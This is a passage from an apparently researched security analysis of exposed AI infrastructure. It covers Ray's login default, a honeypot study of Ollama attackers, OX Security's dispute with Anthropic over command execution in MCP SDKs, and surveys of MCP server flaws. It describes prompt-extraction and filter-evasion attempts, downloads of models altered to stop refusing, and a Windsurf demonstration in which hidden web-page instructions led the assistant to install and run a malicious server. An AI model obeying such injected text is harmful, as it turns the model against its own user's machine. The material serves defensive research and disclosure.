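Eight days after that report, on 26 November 2025, Anyscale released Ray 2.52.0 with an optional login that requires every machine and user of the cluster to share a secret token. The login was off by default. The next day VulnCheck gave that default its own identifier, CVE-2025-34351, with a severity score of 9.3. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck rejected the identifier less than a week later at MITRE's request because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". According to a later note, it also conflicted with the disputed record from 2023. On this reasoning, a vendor can largely decide whether an insecure default counts as a vulnerability by documenting the assumptions behind its product's security.

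Anyscale did accept a closely related flaw as a vulnerability. Ray was supposed to refuse jobs sent by web pages, but a malicious page could get around the check in Firefox or Safari and run commands on the laptop of a developer who visited it. Writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) explains that researchers reported the flaw privately and version 2.52.0 fixed it. CISA added it to KEV on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. In both cases an attacker's code ran through the same job interface. But this flaw got a patch, an advisory and a version number that scanners could look for, because the web page had bypassed a protection that Ray itself was meant to provide.

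Saglam wrote in August 2026 that the token login was still optional. Anyscale has since begun to make it the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on when a program starts a new cluster on its own machine, and 2.61 extends it to all clusters. An operator who starts a cluster by hand without a token gets a warning in 2.59, but according to Ray's development documentation, the cluster won't start in 2.61 unless the operator creates a token or turns the login off. Older installations stay open until someone upgrades them. Ray still needs a controlled network because the tokens never expire and travel unencrypted over HTTP.

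Ray's default is changing almost three years after the first reports, and nobody has settled whether the old default was a vulnerability. Requiring a login by default in 2023 would probably have stopped most of the attacks Oligo described, since they relied on an API that accepted jobs from anyone.

### A decoy Ollama server

Ollama servers are usually exposed because their owners choose to open them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that a new installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but that its API requires no login. If the owner opens the port to the internet, anyone can list, use, download, copy or create models.

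In *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis of the Technical University of Denmark studied who visits exposed Ollama servers and what they try. They built a honeypot called Ollure that imitates Ollama's API with no model behind it, so it was cheap to run and gave attackers no working server to take over.

They wrote two versions. The simpler one always showed the same list of models and gave the same reply to every prompt. The other kept track of what a visitor had done until 30 minutes passed without a request, so a model the visitor had "downloaded" then appeared in the list. It could also do basic arithmetic and repeat a phrase on request. Ollure delayed its answers to match a real server, taking two to three seconds to answer a prompt and more than eight minutes to "download" a model with eight billion parameters.

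The researchers ran both versions of the decoy at each of two sites, a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and their university's network, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Over those 84 days, the four deployments recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 source addresses.

| What visitors requested | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
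| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| A change to the models, such as a download or deletion | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic, while the median at each decoy was two or three requests per address. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic problems, such as 7 multiplied by 8, which the researchers think visitors used to check that a model was present or to identify it.

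The more serious attempts fell into two groups. In the first, attackers targeted the infrastructure and treated Ollama as ordinary server software. Some entered a file path in place of a model name, hoping to reach cloud credentials or SSH keys. Others entered a web address to make the server fetch data from its own internal network. A few hid commands for installing a cryptocurrency miner in the definition of a new model. Another 27 requests planted what the researchers call "begware", a message telling the owner that intruders had found a flaw and asking for a bitcoin donation.

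Visitors attacked the model through prompts, trying to extract its hidden instructions, earlier users' conversations or passwords. They sometimes switched languages to get around filters. Some offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to see whether it would act as an agent. In the oddest attempt, a visitor created a model called Drakonchik, an AI "with a soul" instructed to recruit students for a supposed research institute.

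Elzer and colleagues sorted the model names and prompts with pattern-matching rules and by hand, then matched the behaviour to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics attackers use against AI systems. They found examples of 14 of the 16 tactics they considered. The other two, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines, were hardly possible on an isolated decoy. The behaviour was varied, but they applied the tactic labels loosely. Ordinary use of the API counted as "initial access" because there was no login to break, and "exfiltration" covered test requests to a decoy that had no data to steal. The paper gives no overall number of attacks, which is probably wise because a request for the model list looks much the same whether it comes from a research scanner or an attacker.

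### What a decoy without a model misses

The Ollure decoys can record what visitors try first, but they provide much less evidence of what visitors would do with a working server. The simpler version gave a stock reply when asked to multiply 7 by 8, so visitors who tried this had good reason to leave. The other version could answer that question, but 1,536 prompts asked it to reverse a string of random letters, and the paper describes no rule for doing so. The decoys probably lost the more careful visitors on tests like these, including any who wanted a model for sustained work.

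Some gaps in the data seem to result from the decoys' lack of a working model. Visitors made 501 requests to download models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, yet the decoys received only 19 prompts for harmful content, such as drug recipes. The researchers also saw nobody using the servers to attack third parties, and no prompt injection hidden in material for the model to read. This doesn't show that such attacks are rare on real servers. The researchers suggest adding a small working model in future, though that would bring back some of the cost and risk they had avoided.

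*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a second set of decoys, which Lenhard's company, Vectoral, launched in late October to gather data for its fraud-detection product. The 14 decoys imitated Ollama and two other kinds of model server, and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers, close to the Danish figure. But requests for model output came from only about 6% of the addresses, compared with at least 36% at Ollure. The products and dates were different, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for open servers in general.

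### How many servers are open

The security company Rapid7 made the latest internet-wide count on 10 November 2026, when it scanned for open AI servers and read the list of models on each one. Cornelißen reports that it found 7,675 open Ollama servers, with the most in Germany (1,306), followed by China and the United States. Elzer and colleagues cite two much higher counts, nearly 20,000 Ollama servers in Shodan and 152,137 that Xu and colleagues observed over 362 days.

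The largest of these figures is about 20 times the smallest, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted. Rapid7's figure is a snapshot. The figure from Xu and colleagues is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly and may include a server more than once if its address changed. A search engine such as Shodan can also list machines that have since gone offline.

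An exposed server is one that strangers can reach, and a vulnerable server is one on which they can do something its owner didn't intend. With Langflow, the difference depended largely on the version and settings. With Ollama the version matters less, because a fully updated server that answers without a login is still open to anyone, while an outdated one behind a firewall is out of a stranger's reach. A scan that records only product names and versions will therefore misjudge both. (Counts of exposed MCP servers have similar problems.)

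Checking for a login helps show whether a server is open to anyone, but it isn't conclusive either. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the rest may have had another kind of protection, such as a login page built into the product.

Attacks on a server are even harder to detect from outside. Rapid7's scan came closer than most because a model that a stranger downloads or creates stays in the server's list. It found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. Of these, 3,091 had marker entries with names such as "verif_sys", some of which included the server's own address. The scan also found models downloaded from a bare IP address instead of a named site on 1,817 servers.

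A marker suggests that a stranger was able to change the server, but not that they stole or damaged anything, and researchers may have left some of the markers. Strangers who only used the models already there, or who deleted the models they added, would leave nothing in the list. The number of harmful break-ins is therefore probably lower than 4,209, and the number of servers that strangers have used is probably higher.

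## The dispute over command execution in MCP's official SDKs

Anyscale's dispute over Ray concerned a single product. In January 2026 the security firm OX Security made a similar complaint about MCP's official SDKs, which many products use. Anthropic answered that the SDKs worked as intended.

### How a setting becomes a command

An MCP client starts a local server through the stdio (standard input/output) transport. The client writes requests to the server's standard input and reads the answers from its standard output, two text channels that an operating system gives each program.

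The client has to know which program to launch. Cantina, a security firm, reproduces the code for this step in the Python and TypeScript SDKs. Both accept a program name, a list of arguments and optional settings, and have the operating system run the resulting command. A normal entry might name Python and the file that contains the server. The SDKs don't check that the program is an MCP server before starting it, and the only evidence that it is one is its reply to the client's first message. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the program is something else, the client returns an error, but the program has already run.

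Whoever controls the configuration therefore controls the command. On a developer's own laptop, that is normally the developer, who could run any program anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product takes the configuration from a web form, a network request or text that an AI agent has read. The SDK provides the ability to launch a program, and the application determines who can use it.

Neither side disputes any of this. Cantina quotes the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from the MCP maintainers' own meeting notes of 31 March 2026.

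### From private report to publication

According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw that Anthropic calls a feature*, OX began its research in November 2025 and contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic who promotes his own agent security tool, quotes Anthropic's reply as given in OX's longer report: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Nine days after the first contact, Anthropic added advice to MCP's security policy to use stdio adapters with caution, but it did not change the code.

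OX also made more than 30 disclosures to projects across the MCP ecosystem, and some projects were slow to respond. It notified Langflow's maintainers on 11 January and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March, the day attackers were first seen exploiting a different Langflow flaw. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. OX published on 15 April, 98 days after first writing to the company.

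Most of what is known about Anthropic's position comes from OX. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for comment but got no reply, and notes that the company had issued no public statement. There was also some doubt about whose decision it was. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX's first message, though OX still described the protocol as Anthropic's.

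### Four ways to reach the command

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* covers 17 products, three of them unnamed, and sorts them into four families by how an attacker gets a command into the configuration.

The largest family has 11 products. Each lets users add an MCP server through a settings page or a network request, and passes the command they enter to the SDK. Langflow and the chatbot framework Langchain-Chatchat let anyone do this without an account. Bisheng requires an account, but anyone can register for one. Attackers can target GPT Researcher even when it runs only on the user's own computer, because a malicious web page the user visits can send it the MCP server settings.

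Flowise and Upsonic had tried to prevent such attacks by allowing only a few programs, such as Python and npx, which runs JavaScript packages. OX got past both restrictions by naming an allowed program and putting its own command in the arguments.

The third family involves coding assistants that can edit the file listing a user's MCP servers. In OX's demonstration against Windsurf, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from an attacker's website. When Windsurf requested the page, the site sent it different text with hidden instructions, and Windsurf added a malicious server to the file and started it. OX calls this a zero-click attack, which is slightly overstated because the victim has to visit the site and copy the prompt. Other assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code, asked the user to approve the edit, so their developers did not consider the problem a vulnerability. OX says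 users could approve an edit without knowing what it contained.

In the last family, the product's web page lets users add only remote servers, but its backend still accepts a stdio entry if someone alters the request. OX ran commands on six production platforms, including Letta, a platform for building agents, where it used this method. Tests on live services give stronger evidence than tests on a private copy, but they carry the legal risks described earlier unless the operator has agreed to the testing.

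The fourth family in OX's first post, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, was instead malicious entries in MCP registries, the directories where users look for servers. OX submitted a harmless trial package to 11 registries. Nine accepted it, and VentureBeat reports that they did so without a security review. The test shows that a listing is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the package. Malicious listings are also a separate problem from command execution in the SDKs, because a malicious server that a user chooses to install will run whether or not the SDK restricts commands from strangers.

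The status of the 14 named products, mostly as of April and May 2026, was as follows. Some may have changed since.

| Product | CVE identifier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | None for this finding | All versions affected |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported, no fix listed |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported, no fix listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
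| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported, no fix listed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Fixed |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported; official hosted service unaffected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported, no fix listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Fixed in 3.1.0 |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported, fix unconfirmed |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed |
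| Letta | None | Hosted service fixed; all versions of the software affected |

The identifiers come from the advisory because the first post gave Bisheng and Jaaz the same one. The advisory probably also contains an error, since it lists Flowise versions above 3.1.0 as affected, whereas Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* names 3.1.0 as the version with the fix.

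### What happened to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to many models, published the fullest account of a fix. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. LiteLLM's fix accepts only seven programs by default and checks the program's name again when the server starts. It also allows only administrators to use the feature for testing a new MCP server.

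The list of allowed programs is probably the weaker part of this fix. It includes npx, Python and Docker, each of which can run almost anything with suitable arguments, and the checks Dholakia and Jaffer describe cover only the program's name. OX had exploited the same gap in Flowise. The administrator rule matters more because it limits who can enter a command.

Attackers did exploit the testing feature, which has a separate identifier, CVE-2026-42271 (Snyk, *Command Injection Affecting litellm package*, 2026). CISA added it to KEV on 8 June, according to Halting Problems (2026). Security advisories published the same day described how to exploit it without a login by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a Python web framework. This weakened the reassurance that an attacker needed a key, at least for anyone who had not updated.

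OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) shows that MITRE reserved OX's identifier on 4 March but did not publish the record until 15 July, three months after OX's advisory. A company that searched for the identifier in June would have found no CVE record, even though CISA had already listed an overlapping flaw and one update fixed both.

### How many systems were at risk

OX claims 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers in its headline. The first figure combines downloads of several packages. flyingpenguin's post lists 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another library for building MCP software, which alone add up to 152 million.

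That total is a poor measure of the number of vulnerable systems. FastMCP relies on the official SDK, so one installation can count more than once, and Patch Day Alert points out that automated builds and mirror sites inflate download counts. Many developers download the SDK to write a server, but the disputed code is in the client. Even an application that starts local servers is safe from this attack if only its owner can choose the command.

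OX found 7,374 public servers through Shodan and, VentureBeat reports, extrapolated from them to the second figure, a total of 200,000. Scans can't detect stdio connections, but they can find the web interface of a product such as Langflow, so OX presumably counted products with a known weakness. It found 915 public copies of Langflow. The estimate therefore measures potential exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

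### The case for changing the SDKs

The dispute doesn't depend on those totals. OX's best evidence is that separate teams kept making the same mistake. Its advisory also lists five flaws that other researchers had reported separately, including ones in Cursor, the chat application LibreChat and MCP Inspector. MCP Inspector is the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, so even developers close to the protocol had let untrusted input reach a command. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that version 0.14.1 fixed the Inspector flaw.

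OX also argues that the SDKs give developers no warning. Code that launches one fixed script looks almost the same as code that launches whatever a visitor has typed. Flowise tried to vet its input and failed, which suggests that telling every application to do its own vetting will produce many incomplete filters. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control."

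OX proposed four remedies:

- run only servers declared in advance in a manifest
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable commands
- make registries require security manifests signed by verified developers

OX overstates the benefit when it claims that one change in the SDKs would protect every downstream project at once. Products would first have to adopt the new SDK, and some would need rewriting. Blocking dangerous programs would also run into the problem OX exposed at Flowise.

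A manifest would do more, because it would stop a stranger from entering a new command in a web form, provided the stranger couldn't also edit the manifest. It would not have helped much against the Windsurf attack if the assistant could write to the manifest as easily as it wrote to the existing file. For Langflow, it would have closed only one route, since the automatic login already let strangers run Python without MCP.

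The "dangerous mode" switch is the most practical of the four. An SDK receives a command as plain text, with no record of whether a developer or a stranger wrote it, so the switch would have to apply to every stdio server or rely on developers to declare which commands can change. Either way, some developers would turn it on without thinking. But they would have to do so explicitly in the code, where reviewers could search for it. LiteLLM's developers might have noticed the problem sooner if they'd had to declare that their gateway accepted arbitrary commands.

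### The case for leaving them alone

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of stdio, which is to launch programs. In VentureBeat's account, Anthropic reasons that someone who can write the configuration already has authority to run commands on that machine. Anthropic also argues that if the SDK allowed only certain programs, it would either stop people from running legitimate servers or move the danger into the allowed programs. Its final reason is that a general-purpose protocol has to work for products with very different needs, and only the application can determine which of its users to trust.

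The problem is also easier to fix in the application. Cantina recommends that a product keep a catalogue of approved servers, let users pick one by name, and look up the command itself. This resembles OX's manifest, and any product can adopt it without waiting for a new SDK. An application that accepts database queries or file names from untrusted users must likewise check them, and few people would ask the operating system to refuse to open files instead.

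Many vendors agreed with Anthropic, or at least declined to act. OX Security gives a partial list of 13 rejected reports:

| Type of software | Projects that rejected the report |
|---|---|
| Protocol and libraries | MCP, LangChain's MCP adapters, FastMCP, browser-use, an AWS Labs project for running MCP servers, NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit |
| Coding assistants | Gemini CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor |
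| Applications | OpenHands, PromptFoo, Firebase Studio |

Some said their product exists to let users run code. Library developers said they only provided the connection and that application authors had to secure it. Others relied on a sandbox that kept one user's commands away from other users' data. OX accepts this, but notes that an intruder could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic.

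flyingpenguin treats five of the replies as the same answer, but they differ. FastMCP wrote that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Google's reply about Gemini CLI called it a "known issue" with no fix planned soon, which concedes rather more.

Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, makes the most detailed case against OX's framing. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells security software that monitors running programs. He accepts that the flaws in individual products were real, but argues that if a configuration file containing a command is a vulnerability, so are many ordinary developer tools. Installing a package with npm can run a script written by the package's author. Jupyter, a tool for running code in notebooks, has launched programs named in configuration files for about a decade. A development container, a ready-made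 coding environment, can run a command on the user's own computer when they open a folder.

His example of where he would draw the line comes from Git, which developers use to track code changes. Git runs scripts from a particular folder, and nobody calls that a flaw. In 2024, however, a crafted repository could write its own script into that folder while a user was copying the repository. That counted as a vulnerability, CVE-2024-32002, because an outsider's input had reached a place that only the user should control.

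Hirschberg rates MCP's protection as middling among these tools, because programs such as Claude Desktop and Cursor ask for approval of each server and need a restart. That comparison suits coding assistants better than the rest of OX's findings. Only one of the 14 named products, Windsurf, is in the coding assistant family. Most of the others accept commands through a web interface or a network request, where the person entering the command may be a stranger to the machine's owner. These cases are closer to the Git vulnerability Hirschberg discusses than to his example of a developer installing a package.

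He does accept that AI agents create a new problem. Developer tools assume that a person has looked at a configuration file before the computer acts on it, but an agent can now rewrite that file after reading a malicious web page. He suggests tying approval to the file's exact contents, so that any edit requires a new approval. That would have interrupted the Windsurf attack, though the safeguard still depends on users reading what they approve.

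Hirschberg's is the better test of what counts as a vulnerability. The flaw arises where a product lets an outsider choose the command, and the product's developers can fix it there. But a library can work as designed and still make mistakes too easy. The repeated failures are a good reason to add a warning or a safer default to the SDKs, even if their present behaviour doesn't warrant a CVE. The NSA guide also divides the responsibility, describing MCP's design as "flexible and underspecified" and calling for both clearer specifications and more careful implementation.

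### What the MCP project accepts as a vulnerability

The MCP project had recognised part of the danger before OX started its research. On 22 July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring clients that install local servers with one click to show the complete command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to agree. The proposal has since become a final standard. It protects a user who can see and understand the command, but it does not cover a web service that accepts a command from a visitor, or an agent that edits the configuration file directly.

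By March 2025, Anthropic's *Security Policy* for an MCP SDK directed people to report vulnerabilities privately through the company's HackerOne programme. By late February 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its example servers directed them to report SDK flaws through GitHub's private advisory system instead. The switch came before OX published and is consistent with MCP's move out of Anthropic's sole control.

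The Model Context Protocol project now accepts private reports for the specification and every official SDK. Maintainers who receive a report must check whether other SDKs have the same flaw, then coordinate so that fixes and advisories can come out together. This multi-party disclosure within one project suits MCP well because an advisory for one of its ten official SDKs could show attackers where to look in the other nine. If the flaw is in the specification, the SDK maintainers refer it to the specification's maintainers. Finders get CVE identifiers through GitHub.

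The arrangement covers the official SDKs but not the products built on them. OX had to contact the developers of those products itself, and a coordinator would have had to do the same. The project's summary of its policy also gives no deadline for an answer or a fix.

The policy lists behaviours that the project considers intentional and will not treat as vulnerabilities. It states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." Under its trust model, a malicious local server can already run code because someone chose to start it, and a malicious client already controls any server it starts. If one crashes or overloads the other over stdio, the project wants an ordinary bug report. The same flaw counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it through a remote transport or use it to escape a sandbox.

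Publishing such a list helps finders learn in advance what the maintainers will reject, and helps application developers see which protections the SDK leaves to them. The stdio rule still doesn't quite answer OX, because it deals with a client and server that are already connected. In OX's main examples, an outsider chooses what the client will start, before there is any server to trust.

The list may well be a response to the dispute. By 4 April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the Python SDK already included a request for private reports through GitHub but no list of intended behaviours. This is suggestive evidence at best, because the project's central policy could have contained such a list earlier. The January advice to use stdio adapters with caution is the only policy change that clearly came a few days after OX's report.

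The list also affects which reports get a CVE. GitHub assigns the project's CVEs through advisories that the maintainers handle, so a report they reject as intended behaviour won't normally get one that way. Unlike Ray's missing login, which had a disputed CVE record, the stdio behaviour has no CVE of its own, so scanners have to check for each affected product separately.

The SDKs seem to work much as they did before. As of 1 May 2026, VentureBeat had found no change in how they handle stdio commands, and the current policy still describes a client that starts a server with privileges similar to its own. The project now has a forum for discussing a different default, the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group. It examines threats, helps finders reach the right maintainer and passes proposals to the groups that can act on them. Its remit includes isolating stdio servers and setting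 common security defaults across the SDKs.

Anyone can join the group, which holds monthly calls and publishes its notes. The Model Context Protocol project's communication rules reserve private channels for security incidents and a few other sensitive matters. They also require a public record of each technical decision, including the options considered and the reasons for the choice. If the maintainers reconsider OX's proposed "dangerous mode", the rules would require them to explain their decision publicly.

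## Scanning thousands of MCP servers

OX's dispute with Anthropic was about code in a handful of SDKs, but there are tens of thousands of MCP servers, many of which belong to individual developers. Researchers can assess the security of these servers by contacting running ones over the internet or by reading published source code. Internet scans miss local servers, and published code doesn't show how a particular machine is set up.

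### Contacting live servers

The usual estimate of the number of MCP servers online comes from Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Censys began scanning for them on 24 April 2026, had found 12,520 services four days later, and had more than 21,000 in its data by 6 May. It requested each server's list of tools but did not run any of them. Based on the tool names, 687 services appeared able to control the machine they ran on, and about 90 servers offered tools with names such as "run_command". Censys cautions that such a tool may be a dummy or may require a credential when called.

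For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two internet search engines and kept the 7,973 that completed an MCP handshake. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29.00% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program access to an account elsewhere without sharing their password. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. One exposed a company's internal customer database of more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

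The researchers were then able to test the OAuth logins on only 119 of 2,428 servers. The rest didn't let new clients register automatically, duplicated other servers, failed to respond properly or admitted only a company's own users. All 119 had at least one flaw. The researchers' tool raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand.

In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) went further and called tools on strangers' servers with crafted input. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers, audited 414, and found 68 reportable flaws. One server put search terms straight into a database query. Another would fetch any web address a caller supplied, including the internal address where Amazon's cloud issues credentials to its machines. This flaw is called server-side request forgery because the attacker makes the server send requests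 from inside its owner's network.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth. The audit excluded servers that rejected its probes, probably including many with a working login. A server without OAuth may also still require a key. The third run also counted servers that required no credential, and found 106 out of 464, or 22.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, a smaller share lacked OAuth (69.6%), but a larger share required no credential (40.6%).

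Padilla also reports 687 unprotected tools for running commands, across 640 servers. Censys reports exactly the same number of services with system control, from a population about 20 times larger. Because Padilla used Censys data, the figure shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone explains the match.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Some were probably test deployments or developers' laptops that had gone offline, and may have come back. The missing servers included nine of the 41 rated critical. Padilla first describes those nine as repaired or shut down, but later accepts that a server's disappearance doesn't show that anyone fixed it.

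### Reading the source code

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39,884 public code repositories. Its tool first traces whether text that an AI agent passes to a server can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without an adequate check. The tool then starts its own copy of the server and writes prompts until an agent triggers the operation or the attempts run out. The second step matters because agents often rewrote a suspicious value into a harmless one before sending it. The team confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws this way.

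They also tested their tool and two existing scanners on 130 servers that experts had judged free of these flaws. Their tool raised no false alarms, while Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 32 servers and MCPSafetyScanner wrongly flagged 56. On 130 vulnerable servers, their tool missed 10, or 7.7%. But it had originally found the flaw in 67 of those 130 servers. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%.

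*Hunt Them All* describes a search of about 19,000 repositories that Oliveira and Fiser carried out for the security company Trend Micro. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers randomly sampled 2,287 of those, had a different model check them, and reviewed the 438 it kept. They judged 93 exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

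They then applied that 4.1% to the 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable. But 4.1% is a share of flagged findings, not repositories. Applied to 15,000 findings, it gives about 610 flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws seem to have come from 68 repositories, so a comparable estimate would be roughly 450 vulnerable repositories at most, not counting real flaws that the AI checker threw out.

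In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) started from the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for 31 patterns associated with known weaknesses, without running or contacting any server.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Evidence behind the main result | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
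| Censys | 12,520 live services | Names of advertised tools | 687 services appeared to offer system control |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Response to a connection without credentials | 40.55% required no login |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Response to crafted input, then manual review | 68 reportable flaws |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Successful attack on a private copy | 106 flaws |
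| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | AI review, then manual review of a sample | 4.1% of sampled findings exploitable |
| Kraishan | Code for 14,353 registered servers | Text patterns, with a sample checked by hand | 11.14% with a high-severity finding |

### How false positives change a headline

In Kraishan's study, the scanner found at least one high-severity pattern on 11.14% of servers. To estimate how many findings were real, Kraishan checked a sample of 42 from each class by hand. Multiplying each class's count by the share of its sample that was real gives a corrected figure.

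| High-severity class | Servers flagged | Real findings in the sample of 42 | Corrected number of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 1,373 | 30 | 981 |
| Command injection | 152 | 7 | 25 |
| Passing a caller's token to another service | 98 | 33 | 77 |

The corrected counts add up to 1,083 servers, or about 7.5% of the 14,353; Kraishan gives roughly 7.6%. The correction lowers the headline figure by about a third and the command injection figure by five-sixths, from 1.06% to 0.18%. A scanner can easily recognise a setting that turns off the login, but it has much more trouble telling whether text will reach a command line. One person did all the checking, and the method doesn't account for flaws that the scanner missed, so 7.6% is still an estimate.

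Published rates for request forgery vary widely. Kraishan's corrected rate is 0.95%. Padilla's tests flagged it on 29 of 414 servers, or 7.0%. CloudSEK, a security company, cites 36.7% from BlueRock Security's analysis of more than 7,000 servers. The studies drew on different populations and required different levels of proof, so their figures can't be averaged or read as a trend. The 106 flaws that Sun and colleagues confirmed are a good minimum because each came with a working attack, but their tool covered only three types of flaw and three programming languages.

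### Servers that change after installation

Kraishan's more original finding is that servers' registry entries often change over time. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many silent changes only reworded the description, so that percentage is less alarming than it sounds.

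More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same registry name. The protocol does not notify users who had already installed one. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so an owner can change what a tool does without leaving a trace there.

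This makes ordinary advisories less useful, because the owner of a remote server can fix or reintroduce a flaw without users installing anything. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that users be asked to consent again when a server's host changes. Until then, client software could store the host it first connected to and warn the user if the host changes.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suspects that immature development practices lead to both. If so, frequent silent changes would be an easily checked warning sign of high-severity findings, but not their cause.

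### What happened to the reports

Before reporting a vulnerability, a finder has to identify someone to notify. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a further OX Security study of more than 15,000 MCP servers. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX again found that marketplaces did no vetting. Some listings pointed to expired domains, and others to machines behind consumer tunnels, which are services that make a home or office computer reachable from the internet. An expired domain may have no owner to notify, and whoever registers it next could receive the agents' requests.

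Padilla sent most reports through GitHub's private advisory system, with a 90-day embargo. Many developers had no security contact or published process. Some fixed the flaw within 24 hours, some did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running on public servers. When private reporting was unavailable, Padilla opened an issue in the project's repository. These issues are usually public, so they should ask only for a private contact.

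At the time of the paper, 19 of Padilla's 68 advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo. The work had taken about ten weeks, less than the 90-day limit, so the 19 probably became public because maintainers had responded. Padilla had not yet published response rates or repair times. The maintainers of one server in the examples above released a patch, and those of the other restricted its tool to approved sites.

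Zhou and colleagues obtained nine CVE identifiers, including one for the open customer database. Padilla wrongly writes that they disclosed nothing to vendors. Sun and colleagues reported all 106 flaws they found to the developers and had 67 identifiers when they published, but they don't say how many flaws were fixed. An identifier means that a numbering authority accepted a report, but the flaw may still be there. Oliveira and Fiser don't mention reporting the 93 flaws they found.

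Kraishan found some apparently working passwords and keys in public code and reported them to the code-hosting platform and the companies that issued them. An issuer can cancel a key even if the server's developer never replies, while most other kinds of report depend on the developer to act.

### The same mistake by five owners

Larger organisations are easier to reach. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five owners had fixed request forgery flaws after an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported them. The owners were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

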